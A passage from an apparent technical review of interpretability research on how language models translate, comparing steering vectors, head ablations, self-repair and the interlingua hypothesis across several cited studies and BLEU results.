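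BLEU scores stay about the same whichever direction supplies the equivalence vectors, except in cases involving Wolof, which the model writes poorly. The result is strongest for translation out of English. In the French tests, 19 of the 20 equivalence vectors come from prompts with answers in another language, including nine languages other than English. If these vectors strongly pushed the model toward their own target language, many outputs would be in the wrong language and BLEU would fall. So whatever language signal they carry is too weak to override the language vectors.

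The test is weaker evidence about the language vectors, because these always come from prompts that contain correct translations. They could carry part of the instruction to translate in all 400 combinations, and the scores would look the same. The low scores from steering the target-language heads alone show that this part would not usually be enough to produce a translation, but the three full translations above suggest that the vectors may carry some of the instruction.

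In this respect the language vectors resemble those in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, where the choice of vector matters. Replacing each language's vector with that of the most closely related language lowered the average score from 65.87 to 63.59. Using the most distant language's vector lowered it to 62.10, slightly below the score for random vectors. A related language's vector can sometimes replace a language's own with a small loss. For example, the Catalan vector scored 71.43 on Galician, compared with 73.81 for Galician's own vector.

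Task vectors for emotion classification also transfer across languages, and the language of the examples used to build them makes little difference. Xue and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B which of six emotions a text expresses and scored its answers with macro-F1, a 0 to 100 scale that weights each emotion equally. They built vectors from worked examples in one language and added them to prompts without examples in another. On German texts, the score was 16.9 without a vector, 41.9 with the German vector and 44.1 with the English one. On Russian texts, it was 52.5 without a vector, 74.5 with the Russian vector and 70.7 to 72.4 with vectors from the other four languages.

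A fixed vector has limited control over the output language because it applies the same change to every input. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares worked examples with task vectors, single vectors taken from a prompt with examples and inserted into a run without them. For translating English words into French, accuracy was 84 per cent with the vector and 83 per cent with examples. When the task mixed English-to-French and French-to-English translation, accuracy was 35 per cent with the vector and 54 per cent with examples. The Italian and Spanish results were similar. Language vectors are likely to have the same difficulty, so they suit systems where the target language is known in advance, but not those where it must be worked out from the sentence.

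### Subtracting what the languages share

Subtraction is one way to clean a language vector. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, ran models on the same sentences in many languages and averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each language. They point out that these averages still contain the content of the sentences as well as the language. To remove the content, they subtract the average over all languages:

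r(l) = v(l) − c, where c = (1/|L|) Σ v(l)

Here v(l) is the average for language l, L is the set of languages, and r(l) is the vector they use for steering. To get an answer in a different language from the prompt, they add r(target) − r(source), which pushes the model towards the target language and away from the source language.

The same subtraction would be a useful test of the language vectors of Lasnier and colleagues. Suppose a target-language head's average for English–French prompts is s + f, where s is a translation signal shared by all translation directions and f is a signal for French. Subtracting the average over all directions removes s and leaves f minus the average language signal. If steering with the resulting vector gave "Vrai" more often and full translations less often, the original vector must have carried some of the instruction to translate. If the outputs didn't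 change, the full translations would probably come from the prompt's question-and-answer form.

### One direction's vector and other target languages

Laiyk and colleagues ask a similar question about single words, but without a separate language vector. They build a function vector from English–French, English–German or English–Spanish word pairs, then add it to a prompt that contains no examples. The test set is 120 English words with translations in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. For each word and language, they record how highly the model ranks the first token of the correct translation among all possible next tokens. The measure is

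Δrank = rank without the vector − rank with the vector

so a positive number means that the correct token moved up the list.

The average Δrank was positive for all ten languages, although each vector came from one translation direction. Adding the vector in the middle layers gave the largest gains. Gains were also larger for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese than for the five languages closer to English. Laiyk and colleagues note that this is partly because the correct tokens started much lower in the ranking and had more room to rise, so they also report the ranks before and after the intervention.

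A token's rise in rank may have no effect on what the model writes. Laiyk and colleagues note that a token that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 has improved a great deal but is still far from the top. Average ranks are also sensitive to a few extreme cases. If one word out of 120 moves up by 12,000 places and the others don't move, the average gain is 100 places.

The changes in probability are less even than the changes in rank. For "password" in Llama 3.2 3B, the vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by 21.4 percentage points, and those of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech equivalents by half a point or less. Only the Spanish token became a likely answer. The vector seems to prompt the model to translate but leave it to favour some languages over others. Similarly, steering only the translation heads gave correct sentences in Chinese, Spanish or French.

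The experiments with these vectors don't show whether translation heads carry a language signal. The main results average over the three function vectors, so we can't tell whether the English–French vector helps French more than it helps German. The models also have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

### Translation vectors that correct the language but not the translation

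Wang and colleagues had already used translation heads for steering in 2024, with mixed results. When the prompt named both languages ("English: … German:") but gave no examples, Llama 2 7B answered in the wrong language for 45 per cent of English–German sentences. To prevent this, they averaged the output of each of the top 32 heads over prompts with ten examples, then added the sum of these averages to the residual stream at layer 11.

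Their second, more selective version uses only the 12 heads that ranked in the top 100 for all four directions. They divided the summed vector equally among these heads' positions in the model instead of adding it at one layer. The table converts the relative changes they report into absolute figures.

| Direction | Wrong language: no vector | Wrong language: first version | Wrong language: second version | BLEU: no vector | BLEU: first version | BLEU: second version |
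|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 45.2% | 3.4% | 6.3% | 12.6 | 12.5 | 22.3 |
| English–Chinese | 32.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 16.3 | 19.3 | 20.4 |
| Chinese–English | 4.9% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 17.1 | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| German–English | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 35.3 | 23.4 | 35.2 |

The second version raises BLEU in both directions out of English, lowers it for Chinese–English, and leaves German–English almost unchanged. The gains out of English make Lasnier and colleagues' claim that these vectors reduce wrong-language errors but do not improve translation quality too strong. Spreading the vector over the 12 heads gives better BLEU in all four directions than adding the same sum at a single layer, which supports the way Lasnier and colleagues add their vectors.

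The gain for English–German seems to come almost entirely from correcting the output language. Without any vector, outputs that were in German and free of repetition scored 21.9 BLEU, while those in the wrong language scored 1.7. If the wrong-language outputs became German of the usual quality, the overall score should rise to about 22, which the second version achieves. The first version corrected even more of the wrong-language outputs, yet BLEU stayed at 12.5, so the translations must have become worse. With one worked example in the prompt, the first version also increased the share of English–German outputs that repeat a phrase endlessly, from 1.4 to 8.3 per cent.

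Five worked examples still did better than the second version in the directions that needed the most help, scoring 25.4 BLEU for English–German and 28.9 for English–Chinese. Steering came much closer to the five-example scores in Lasnier and colleagues' experiments, but they used a newer and larger model as well as a different method, so we can't tell whether separate language and equivalence vectors made the difference.

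The 12 heads that Wang and colleagues selected are hard to explain if separate heads set the output language and translate. Their search should find translation heads, because their corrupted prompts keep the output language the same. Lasnier and colleagues identify four heads from an earlier list by Zhang and colleagues as target-language heads in this model, and none of them is among the 12. Yet the vector from the 12 heads cuts wrong-language output by between a third and six-sevenths, depending on the translation direction.

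Part of the answer may be that the prompt already names the target language. A vector that only strengthens the instruction to translate could then make the model act on a language name it would otherwise ignore. Alternatively, the heads' averages may include the output language, because they come from prompts where every answer is in German or Chinese. Running the same vector on prompts without language names would distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues tried five other prompts, but all of them name the language. For English–Chinese, the vector reduced wrong-language output by 53 to 80 per cent with four of them. With the fifth, "What is the Chinese translation of the sentence", the model answered in the wrong language 99 per cent of the time, and the vector lowered this only to 91 per cent. Any Chinese signal in the vector was evidently too weak to overcome the wording of that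 prompt.

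## Removing heads and what fails

In the steering tests, vectors from 1 per cent of each group of heads were enough to make Gemma 3 12B translate without an instruction. The model might still use other heads when a user asks for a translation, so Lasnier and colleagues also gave it an ordinary instruction and switched off the heads they had used for steering.

### How the removal test works

The removal test uses the same prompt as the steering tests, with an instruction such as "Translate from English to French:" in front. The search for heads used examples and no instruction, so this test also shows whether the same heads matter when a prompt only names the languages.

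The researchers set the outputs of the top m per cent of target-language heads and the top n per cent of translation heads to zero while the model writes. They vary m and n separately, including settings where only one group is off, and score each combination. As a control, they switch off (m + n) per cent of all heads at random, drawing new heads for each generation so that the control score doesn't depend on a single draw. When m and n are both 1 in Gemma 3 12B, they compare about 15 chosen heads with about 15 random ones.

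Removing a head requires zeroing its output before the output projection, which mixes the outputs of all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code for the small model GPT-2 that instead zeroed a slice of the projection's output, which removes part of every head's contribution. The effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Lasnier and colleagues record head outputs before the projection when they build steering vectors, and presumably zero them there too.

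### What fails out of English

When Gemma 3 12B translates out of English, switching off about eight target-language heads, 1 per cent of the model's total, stops it from keeping to the target language. It mixes several languages within a sentence, and both language accuracy and BLEU fall sharply. Switching off translation heads lowers quality more gradually and leaves the output language mostly intact, but some outputs are poor translations and many repeat the source. Switching off random heads does much less damage.

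Lasnier and colleagues print four examples for English to French, each with 1 per cent of one group switched off.

| English sentence | Translation heads off | Target-language heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP | Complete French translation | French, then "dióxido de carbono", then English |
| Mice that used to be diabetic | French, without "he added" | French, without "he added" |
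| The main goal of science and its method | One short French sentence with about half the content | An English explanation of the scientific method |
| Aristarchus on the Solar System | Complete French translation | French up to the name, then English |

With the translation heads off, all four outputs are in French, and two are shortened. With the target-language heads off, two outputs change language partway through. Separate functions would produce this pattern, but there are exceptions on both sides. Without the target-language heads, the mice sentence stays in French, and the science sentence loses its meaning as well as its language, because the model explains the scientific method instead of translating what the source says about it. Without the translation heads, two sentences are still translated almost as well, but one of these is weak evidence because the model may have memorised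 the translation. FLORES-200 is public, and the output matches its human reference word for word, including a courtesy title, "M.", that the English lacks.

In the sentence about emissions, the model stops writing French after "de", which is also a Spanish and Portuguese word. In the sentence about Aristarchus, it stops after writing the name in its English spelling. Two cases can't establish a rule, but it would make sense for the model to switch languages where the text so far fits more than one. Once it reaches English, it copies the rest of the source exactly. The prompt names French and the answer already contains several French words, but these aren't enough to keep the model writing in French. The target-language heads therefore seem to be needed throughout the sentence, not only at its start.

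### Why one score is not enough

BLEU penalises mixed-language output heavily because it counts only matches with the French reference. The table compares the two outputs for the Aristarchus sentence with the reference, splitting the text at spaces and ignoring punctuation. (The software that Lasnier and colleagues use divides words into smaller pieces, so its scores would differ.)

| | All French (translation heads off) | French, then English (target-language heads off) |
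|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 15 of 20 | 8 of 19 |
| Two-word sequences | 10 of 19 | 6 of 18 |
| Three-word sequences | 6 of 18 | 4 of 17 |
| Four-word sequences | 3 of 17 | 2 of 16 |
| BLEU | 37 | 23 |

A reader who knows both languages learns the same facts from either output, so the whole difference of 14 points comes from the language.

Language accuracy has the opposite weakness. The classifier gives each output one label, so a half-English sentence counts as either a full success or a full failure. As the test with replaced tokens showed, fastText often misses mixed sentences. Language accuracy also doesn't measure whether a sentence in the wrong language is a translation, so the English paragraph about the scientific method and a faithful Spanish translation would both count as failures.

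BLEU and language accuracy therefore have to be read together. If BLEU falls and language accuracy holds, the model has probably lost the meaning, though it may also be switching languages without the classifier detecting it. If both fall, the model is writing in the wrong language, but it may or may not have kept the meaning. Scoring only the outputs in the requested language would help to show whether it did, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared outputs in German with outputs in other languages.

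The results are also harder to interpret when the model copies the source sentence. If it was asked to translate out of English, the copy is in English, so the classifier records a language failure. But the copy preserves the meaning exactly, which is half of what the instruction asked for. When the removed heads are translation heads, the model may have lost the instruction to translate rather than the choice of output language.

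### What fails into English

The pattern reverses when the model translates into English. Switching off translation heads drastically reduces quality, while switching off target-language heads reduces it more gradually. The output stays in English in both cases.

Lasnier and colleagues attribute this, and the smaller patching scores into English, to the model's mostly English training text, which makes English the default. Target-language heads override this default when the answer should be in French or Hindi, but have nothing to override when it should be in English. The default can still be disrupted, since switching off the heads that matter most for English text stops Mistral 7B from summarising foreign-language articles in English.

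The default to English makes English output a poor test of whether a model still follows the requested language. A model that had lost all control of its output language and always wrote English would score 100 per cent for language accuracy on the ten directions into English and zero on the ten directions out of it. Someone who compressed or edited a multilingual model and checked it only on translation into English would miss this failure. A test of language fidelity has to include output in other languages, preferably including some that the model writes less well.

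When accuracy is near 100 per cent, a change can make a model much less sure of the right word without altering any of its answers. Huang had GPT-2 small copy short word sequences, which it did correctly 99.5 per cent of the time. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which keeps changing when accuracy doesn't. The same measure could show whether the target-language heads contribute to the choice of English, for example by how far the probability of English words falls when those heads are off. Wolof has the opposite problem, because Gemma 3 12B already writes it so poorly that removing heads can't lower the scores very far.

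The English default explains why target-language heads matter less when translating into English, but not why translation heads matter more. One possible reason is that when the model is given an English sentence and told to write French, a translation is the obvious output. Given a French sentence and told to write English, it could also write an English comment, summary or continuation, so its output depends more on the signal to translate. Another possible reason is that scores for translation into English start higher and so have more room to fall. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

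The gradual decline in quality when target-language heads are off is also hard to reconcile with a complete separation of the two functions. The output is still English, so the decline can't come from writing in the wrong language. Some of these heads may also help convey the meaning, as the ones on both lists probably do. Zeroing them may also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to either function.

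### What removal adds to steering

Steering showed that the vectors are sufficient, and removal shows that the model needs the target-language heads to follow an instruction to write French. Ordinary instructions therefore work at least partly through the same heads. But removal can't show that these heads do the job alone. They could carry out one of several necessary steps, and blocking any of those steps would have the same effect.

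Translation heads may still be important for translating out of English, even though performance declines gradually when they are removed. They may have backups, or the language name in the instruction may partly make up for their removal.

For output in languages other than English, target-language heads are needed when the model is given an instruction and, together with translation heads, are enough when it is not. Translation heads meet both conditions most clearly for output in English.

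Which list does more harm when removed depends on the direction, although largely the same heads matter in all 20 directions. This reversal is stronger evidence than either result alone, because if the target-language list simply contained more important heads, removing it would do more harm in both directions. So the two lists differ in function, even if neither has only one function.

### Removing heads in word translation

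Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama 2 7B by their effect on translating single words from English to Chinese, then switched them off one after another, starting with the strongest. The share of words the model translated correctly dropped substantially. Switching off random heads instead changed it by no more than 2 per cent, or about three words on their list of 139 Chinese words.

Their method of removal is milder than setting a head's output to zero. They replace the output with the head's average over prompts in which "Nothing" stands in for the name of the target language. The head still writes what it normally writes in a prompt of that form and loses only what depends on the request for Chinese.

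The word test supports the claim that few heads matter, but it gives little evidence about whether the two functions are separate, because it scores only whether the Chinese word is right. Repeating "cloud" in English, which is a failure to change language, counts as the same error as writing the Chinese for "rain", which is a failure of meaning. Four of the first five heads removed are target-language heads in Lasnier and colleagues' classification, so the early decline in the score probably reflects a loss of the output language.

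Two design choices also make the result look stronger. Zhang and colleagues kept only words that the model translates correctly, so accuracy starts at its maximum, where small losses of confidence don't show. Removing random heads may therefore do more harm than it appears to. They also chose the heads and tested them on the same set of words. Lasnier and colleagues tested on sentences they had not used in the search, which better protects against heads that rank high by chance.

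### Zeros and averages

A head almost never outputs exactly zero during training, so zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Some of the damage could come from these unusual inputs rather than from the missing information. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set of prompts and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

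The choice of reference prompts matters a great deal for a target-language head. Suppose a head writes 8 units along one direction when the prompt asks for French and 2 when it asks for Spanish, so the average of the two is 5.

| Replacement for the head's output | Value | Effect on a prompt that asks for French |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | The signal for French stays |
| Average over French prompts | 8 | Nothing changes |
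| Average over French and Spanish prompts | 5 | The signal no longer favours either language |
| Zero | 0 | The value lies beyond the one for Spanish |

An average over French prompts would leave the output language untouched and make the head look useless. Zero has the opposite problem, because it can push the model towards a wrong language instead of leaving the choice open. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turn this into a scale. If a is the head's normal value and a′ its value on the opposite prompt, then replacing the output with v amounts to a dose of

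λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of +1 is the normal output, 0 is neutral and −1 is the full signal for the opposite answer. Here m is 5 and Δ is −6, so setting the head to zero gives a dose of 10/(−6), or about −1.7, which is unintentionally more than the full signal for Spanish. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgements in four models, not translation, but the arithmetic is the same for any head that distinguishes two answers.

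Replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its average often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for a set of maths word problems. Performance fell by 40.6 per cent with zeros and 36.3 per cent with averages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on individual units. For five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, the effects correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, because the average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. Lasnier and colleagues did most of their work on Gemma 3, so it would be worth repeating the removal with averages over many target languages.

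### The random control

The comparison with random heads shows that the damage isn't just what losing any 15 heads would cause. But random heads are spread evenly over the layers, while the strongest target-language heads in the Gemma models sit from the middle onwards, where losing any head may do more harm. A better control would use heads from the same layers as those being tested. Huang did this with the five heads that matter most for copying in GPT-2 small. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Matching the layers nearly doubled the drop for the control heads, but it was still much smaller than the drop for the copying heads.

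The control also contains some of the heads it is meant to exclude. When the researchers remove 5 per cent of each group, the control is a random tenth of the model's heads, which includes on average a tenth of the heads on the two lists. This overlap makes the control look worse and reduces the difference, so it doesn't undermine the result.

As with the language-specific heads, a group of heads doesn't necessarily serve only one task just because removing it does more harm than removing random heads. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the components that matter for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these did more harm than removing random components of the same kind. But removing the components for a different task did almost as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 points of accuracy under one search method and 5.4 under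 another. Most of the components shared between tasks were the networks that process each position separately, not attention heads, so the result may not apply to groups of heads. Lasnier and colleagues can compare their two groups with each other, which partly answers the objection but doesn't show whether translation heads also serve other tasks. Brinton and colleagues tested that by removing ten heads.

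### Compensation by other parts of the model

Backup heads are one case of what researchers call self-repair, in which the rest of the model offsets part of the damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both the initial loss and the repair. Their prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They zeroed the heads that retrieve the name and tracked its lead over "John" in raw score. The damage that reaches the output is

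H = D − (R + B + N)

where D is what the removed heads used to contribute. R is the relief when heads that normally hold the right name down stop doing so, B is the change in all other components' contributions, and N is a correction for the rescaling before the output.

They compared models at the same initial loss, D = 0.5. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, repair was about 0.55, so the right name was slightly further ahead than before the removal. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 loss remained. The heads that suppress the right name are much stronger in the small model, so a reduction in their suppression offsets more of the loss. If translation works in a similar way, removal tests are fairly accurate for Gemma 3 12B but may understate the importance of heads in Gemma 3 270M. Comparing removal results across model sizes would then mix differences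 in the heads with differences in repair.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that repair is a reaction to damage. In their account, some components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so they oppose it less when it weakens. They tested this by changing the signal in steps. Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 responded significantly, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. Their responses were roughly linear, whereas a component that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat and then risen.

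The difference affects how to look for repair in translation. If the opposition is already present, intact models should have heads or neurons that lower the probability of French words when the output should be French. A search that counts only positive patching scores would miss them. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single answer token, which leaves open what happens in longer outputs, where a model that has lost its French signal for one word can write the next fifty in English.

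## Whether translation heads serve only translation

Lasnier and colleagues scored only translation after switching off translation heads, so their results don't show whether the model also uses those heads for other tasks, such as answering questions or writing ordinary prose. Brinton and colleagues argue for what they call the interlingua hypothesis, that a model translates largely with machinery it also uses within a single language. On this account, the model reads the source sentence into an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language, and then writes the target sentence from it. Continuing a text in one language also requires reading and writing, so translation would need little machinery of its own.

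Three predictions follow. A model's BLEU score for a pair of languages should depend on how well it handles each language separately. The heads that matter most for translation should also matter for tasks within one language. And a model that is weak in a language should translate it better after training on text in that language, even without translations.

Brinton and colleagues limit the claim to models that have finished pretraining, because the shared features may form only if the pretraining data contain translated text. They also expect models to combine several ways of translating. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes translation as a sequence of stages rather than a single step through an interlingua, but a model could still use most of those stages for other tasks.

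### Predicting BLEU from each language separately

Brinton and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B translate FLORES sentences between many languages, with two worked examples in each prompt. They also measured each model's skill in each language separately. One measure is accuracy on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in many languages. Another is MultiBLiMP, which measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart. Eighteen languages have scores on every measure, which gives 306 translation directions.

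The simplest formula for BLEU from source language S to target language T is

BLEU(S, T) = β₀ + β₁ l(S) + β₂ l(T)

where l(S) and l(T) are the skill scores and a regression chooses the β coefficients. In this formula, a better-known source language adds the same number of points whatever the target. A longer version adds the term β₃ l(S) l(T), which lets the benefit of a well-known source depend on the target. The table gives R², the proportion of the variation in BLEU that each formula accounts for.

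| Skill measure | Llama, without the extra term | Llama, with it | Aya, without the extra term | Aya, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU accuracy | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| MultiBLiMP accuracy | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| MultiBLiMP, size of the preference | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Perplexity | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

None of the increases is statistically significant. The grammar scores predict BLEU less well, partly because both models get nearly every pair right in many of the languages.

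The extra term is a narrow test, because it multiplies two general skill scores and can't represent an effect specific to one pair, such as Spanish and Portuguese. A second analysis by Brinton and colleagues is more convincing. They gave each language one score as a source and one as a target, then predicted each pair's BLEU by adding the source language's score to the target language's. These sums account for 93.2 per cent of the variation in BLEU in Llama and 87.9 per cent in Aya, which leaves about 7 and 12 per cent for noise and pair-specific effects combined.

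This is good evidence against separate mechanisms for separate language pairs, but only weak evidence on whether a model has a mechanism for translation in general. A mechanism that only translated, and did so better for French than for Hindi, would produce the same additive pattern. The link with GlobalMMLU could also come from the amount of training text, since a model trained on more French should do better at both French questions and French translation.

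Average BLEU varies 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya. This may be because writing a language is harder than reading it, but Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come from BLEU itself, which depends on how the target language builds its words.

Skill in two languages isn't always enough to translate between them. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on English documents and their Swahili translations. One model saw each document next to its translation for 100 billion tokens, then saw the documents separately for 20 billion. Another had the same training in the opposite order. Both averaged 50.11 per cent on tasks within English and Swahili, but their BLEU scores for translation were 13.18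 and 1.54 respectively. The better translator also scored slightly higher in Swahili, 47.7 against 46.0 per cent, but that hardly explains an eightfold difference in BLEU. The score of 1.54 may partly reflect how that model responds to a translation prompt. In the English–French experiments, a model that saw only paired documents scored 0.24 after 80 billion tokens and 14.23 after 120 billion, and it can hardly have learned French in between.

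### Removing the heads that carry a sentence's content

The heads that Brinton and colleagues find carry a sentence's content, not the instruction to translate. The gap between translation and the two-language control is 5.2-fold for Llama's ten strongest heads and 3.0-fold over all its heads. For Aya, the gaps are 4.3-fold and 2.5-fold. Nine of Llama's ten strongest heads rank in the top 30 for all 56 translation directions, and the other does for 55. The leading heads also have the same sign in almost every direction, so a head that favours the right translation from German to Hindi usually does the same from Hebrew to Spanish.

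All of this could be true of heads that serve only translation, so Brinton and colleagues removed heads and tested the models on other tasks. For each of eight target languages, they chose the ten heads that most favoured the right translation on average across the seven source languages. They replaced each head's output at every token with its average over translation prompts. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads from the same layers. BLEU fell for all eight languages in both models, by roughly twice as much as in the control. Removing any ten heads from those layers would therefore do about half as much damage.

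They then asked the altered models 400 GlobalMMLU questions per language and measured

margin = log p(right answer) − log p(a random wrong answer)

Removing the heads found through translation lowered the margin more than removing random heads did. These heads therefore seem to help with questions in a single language too.

The fall may have another cause. Brinton and colleagues describe only one set of averages, taken over translation prompts, and Lasnier and colleagues' steering experiments show that such averages can push a model to translate. If the quiz used the same averages, ten heads were producing their average output for translation prompts while the model answered quiz questions. The model may have done worse because that output interfered with its answers, rather than because it had lost something it needed. Repeating the quiz with averages over quiz questions would distinguish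 the two explanations.

The evidence from grammar is weaker. The table shows the average preference for the grammatical sentence in MultiBLiMP, measured as a difference in log-probability, and how this preference changes when heads are removed. Brinton and colleagues also tested the ten heads that most oppose the right translation.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference with all heads on | 8.64 | 7.08 |
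| Change without the ten heads that favour the right translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Change without random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Change without the ten heads that oppose the right translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Change without random heads from the same layers as those | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the heads that favour the right translation lowers the preference by about 1 per cent in Llama and less in Aya. Across eight languages and two models, removing these heads does more harm than removing random ones in only 7 of 16 cases. Brinton and colleagues concede that the effect is no larger than the control's, and rely on its direction, which is downward in all 16 cases. But removing random heads also lowers the preference in 14 of the 16. The paper's claim that the most influential translation heads "strongly mediate" grammatical output is much stronger than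 these figures support.

The result is clearer for the heads that oppose the right translation. Removing them raises the preference for grammatical sentences in all 16 cases, always by more than in the control. Some of these heads may make the model less confident in whatever it is about to write, which would work against both correct translations and grammatical sentences. Translation and grammar would then share those heads, but not through a common representation of meaning.

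Patching only at the last token of the prompt is a particular drawback for testing this hypothesis. It misses how the model reads the source sentence, which is the part of translation most likely to use the same heads as ordinary reading.

#### Starting from a task other than translation

A stronger case that translation shares heads with other tasks comes from heads that researchers found without using translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looks for heads that copy whole words. Its prompts repeat a string of random tokens that ends in a word or name of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word's second appearance, a head that copies one token at a time makes "w" more likely. A head that makes "ax" more likely at that point is probably copying the whole word. Feucht and colleagues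 call such heads concept induction heads.

Feucht and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads from Llama 2 7B by replacing each head's output with its average over random documents, which avoids the problem with translation prompts. The model got worse at translating lists of words into English and at giving English synonyms and antonyms, but it copied meaningless strings of tokens as well as before. When they instead removed the heads that copy single tokens, the model failed to copy meaningless strings but could still do the other tasks.

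They also took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt that translates the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". These heads seem to carry the meaning of a word in a form that the model can express in several languages, as the interlingua hypothesis requires. The experiments cover only single words, so they don't show whether the same heads carry the meaning of a sentence.

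### Training on text without translations

To test the third prediction, Brinton and colleagues chose Xhosa, a South African language that the models know poorly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya on 100 million tokens of either unpaired or paired text. The unpaired text was 80 per cent Xhosa and 20 per cent English, French and German, with no translations. The paired text was Xhosa sentences with their English translations, in both directions. The table gives BLEU scores.

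| Direction | Model | Before training | After unpaired text | After paired text | Share of the paired gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English | Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| Xhosa to English | Tiny Aya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
| English to Xhosa | Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| English to Xhosa | Tiny Aya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

The figures of 99 and 73 per cent that Brinton and colleagues emphasise apply only to translation into English. For translation into Xhosa, the results are mixed, and every score is so low that the percentages mean little, since a model that scores 4 BLEU is barely translating.

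The paired and unpaired training also differed in their mix of languages. Some of each paired example is English, so the paired runs probably contained less Xhosa than the unpaired ones. Only the unpaired text included French and German, which probably explains why Llama's French-to-English translation score fell from 43.27 to 38.87 after paired training but only to 42.28 after unpaired training. Brinton and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the lack of pairing.

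When Brinton and colleagues trained Llama on unpaired German text instead of Xhosa, its Xhosa-to-English translation score still rose from 16.84 to 19.13, more than a quarter of the gain from Xhosa text. The same training with Thai left the score at 16.75. Some of the gain from Xhosa text may therefore come from something other than better Xhosa, such as a general change in how the model continues text.

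Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, found a similar split between directions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 translated sentence pairs, plus 40,000 unpaired sentences in English and 40,000 in Odia or Swahili. One version of the model first learned to predict the unpaired sentences as ordinary text, as in Brinton and colleagues' unpaired training, and then trained on the pairs. The other version used back-translation, in which the model translated each unpaired sentence into the other language and learned to recover the original from its own translation.

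Training on ordinary text prediction gave better translations into English than back-translation did, by 2.4 points from Odia and 4.5 from Swahili on XCOMET-XXL, a learned score like COMET. Back-translation was better in the other direction, by 7.7 points into Odia and 16.4 into Swahili. These scores are for sentences like those in the training data. Back-translation did better still, in both directions, when the model chose its own translations more carefully. So training on more text in a language helps a lot with translating it into English, but writing the language seems to need training at producing it from a source sentence, which the simplest interlingua hypothesis doesn't predict.

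### Removing one direction instead of whole heads

Laiyk and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion to Brinton and colleagues. They built function vectors for translating single words, removed them from models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and found almost no effect on other tasks. To remove a vector v, they subtract the part of the residual stream that points the same way:

h′ = h − α (h · u) u, where u = v/|v|

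Setting α to 1 removes the component along u and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. The correct translation ranked lower among the models' possible next tokens, for other target languages as well as the one used to build the vector.

They then tested the altered models on 11 benchmarks, including science questions, everyday reasoning and MMLU questions in German, Spanish and French. Of the 33 scores, 21 stayed the same to two decimal places, 7 rose and 5 fell. Laiyk and colleagues write that accuracy changes by at most 1 or 2 points, but one score in their table drops by 3, from 0.73 to 0.70 for Gemma 2 2B on yes-or-no questions. They don't report the same test with a random direction. Removing one would probably have little effect on the benchmark scores too, because the stream has thousands of dimensions. The important finding is therefore that this direction matters for translation.

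#### How both results can hold

One group removed a direction, and the other removed whole heads. Suppose a head writes 4 units along the translation direction and 3 units along another direction, which helps the model use an earlier sentence to choose an answer. Removing the translation direction takes out the 4 units and leaves the 3, while removing the head takes out both. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this loss of unrelated functions as a general problem with ablation. Removing a direction also takes out what every earlier component has written along it, including heads that no one has identified as translation heads. It can therefore harm translation more than removing a few heads does, and harm other abilities less.

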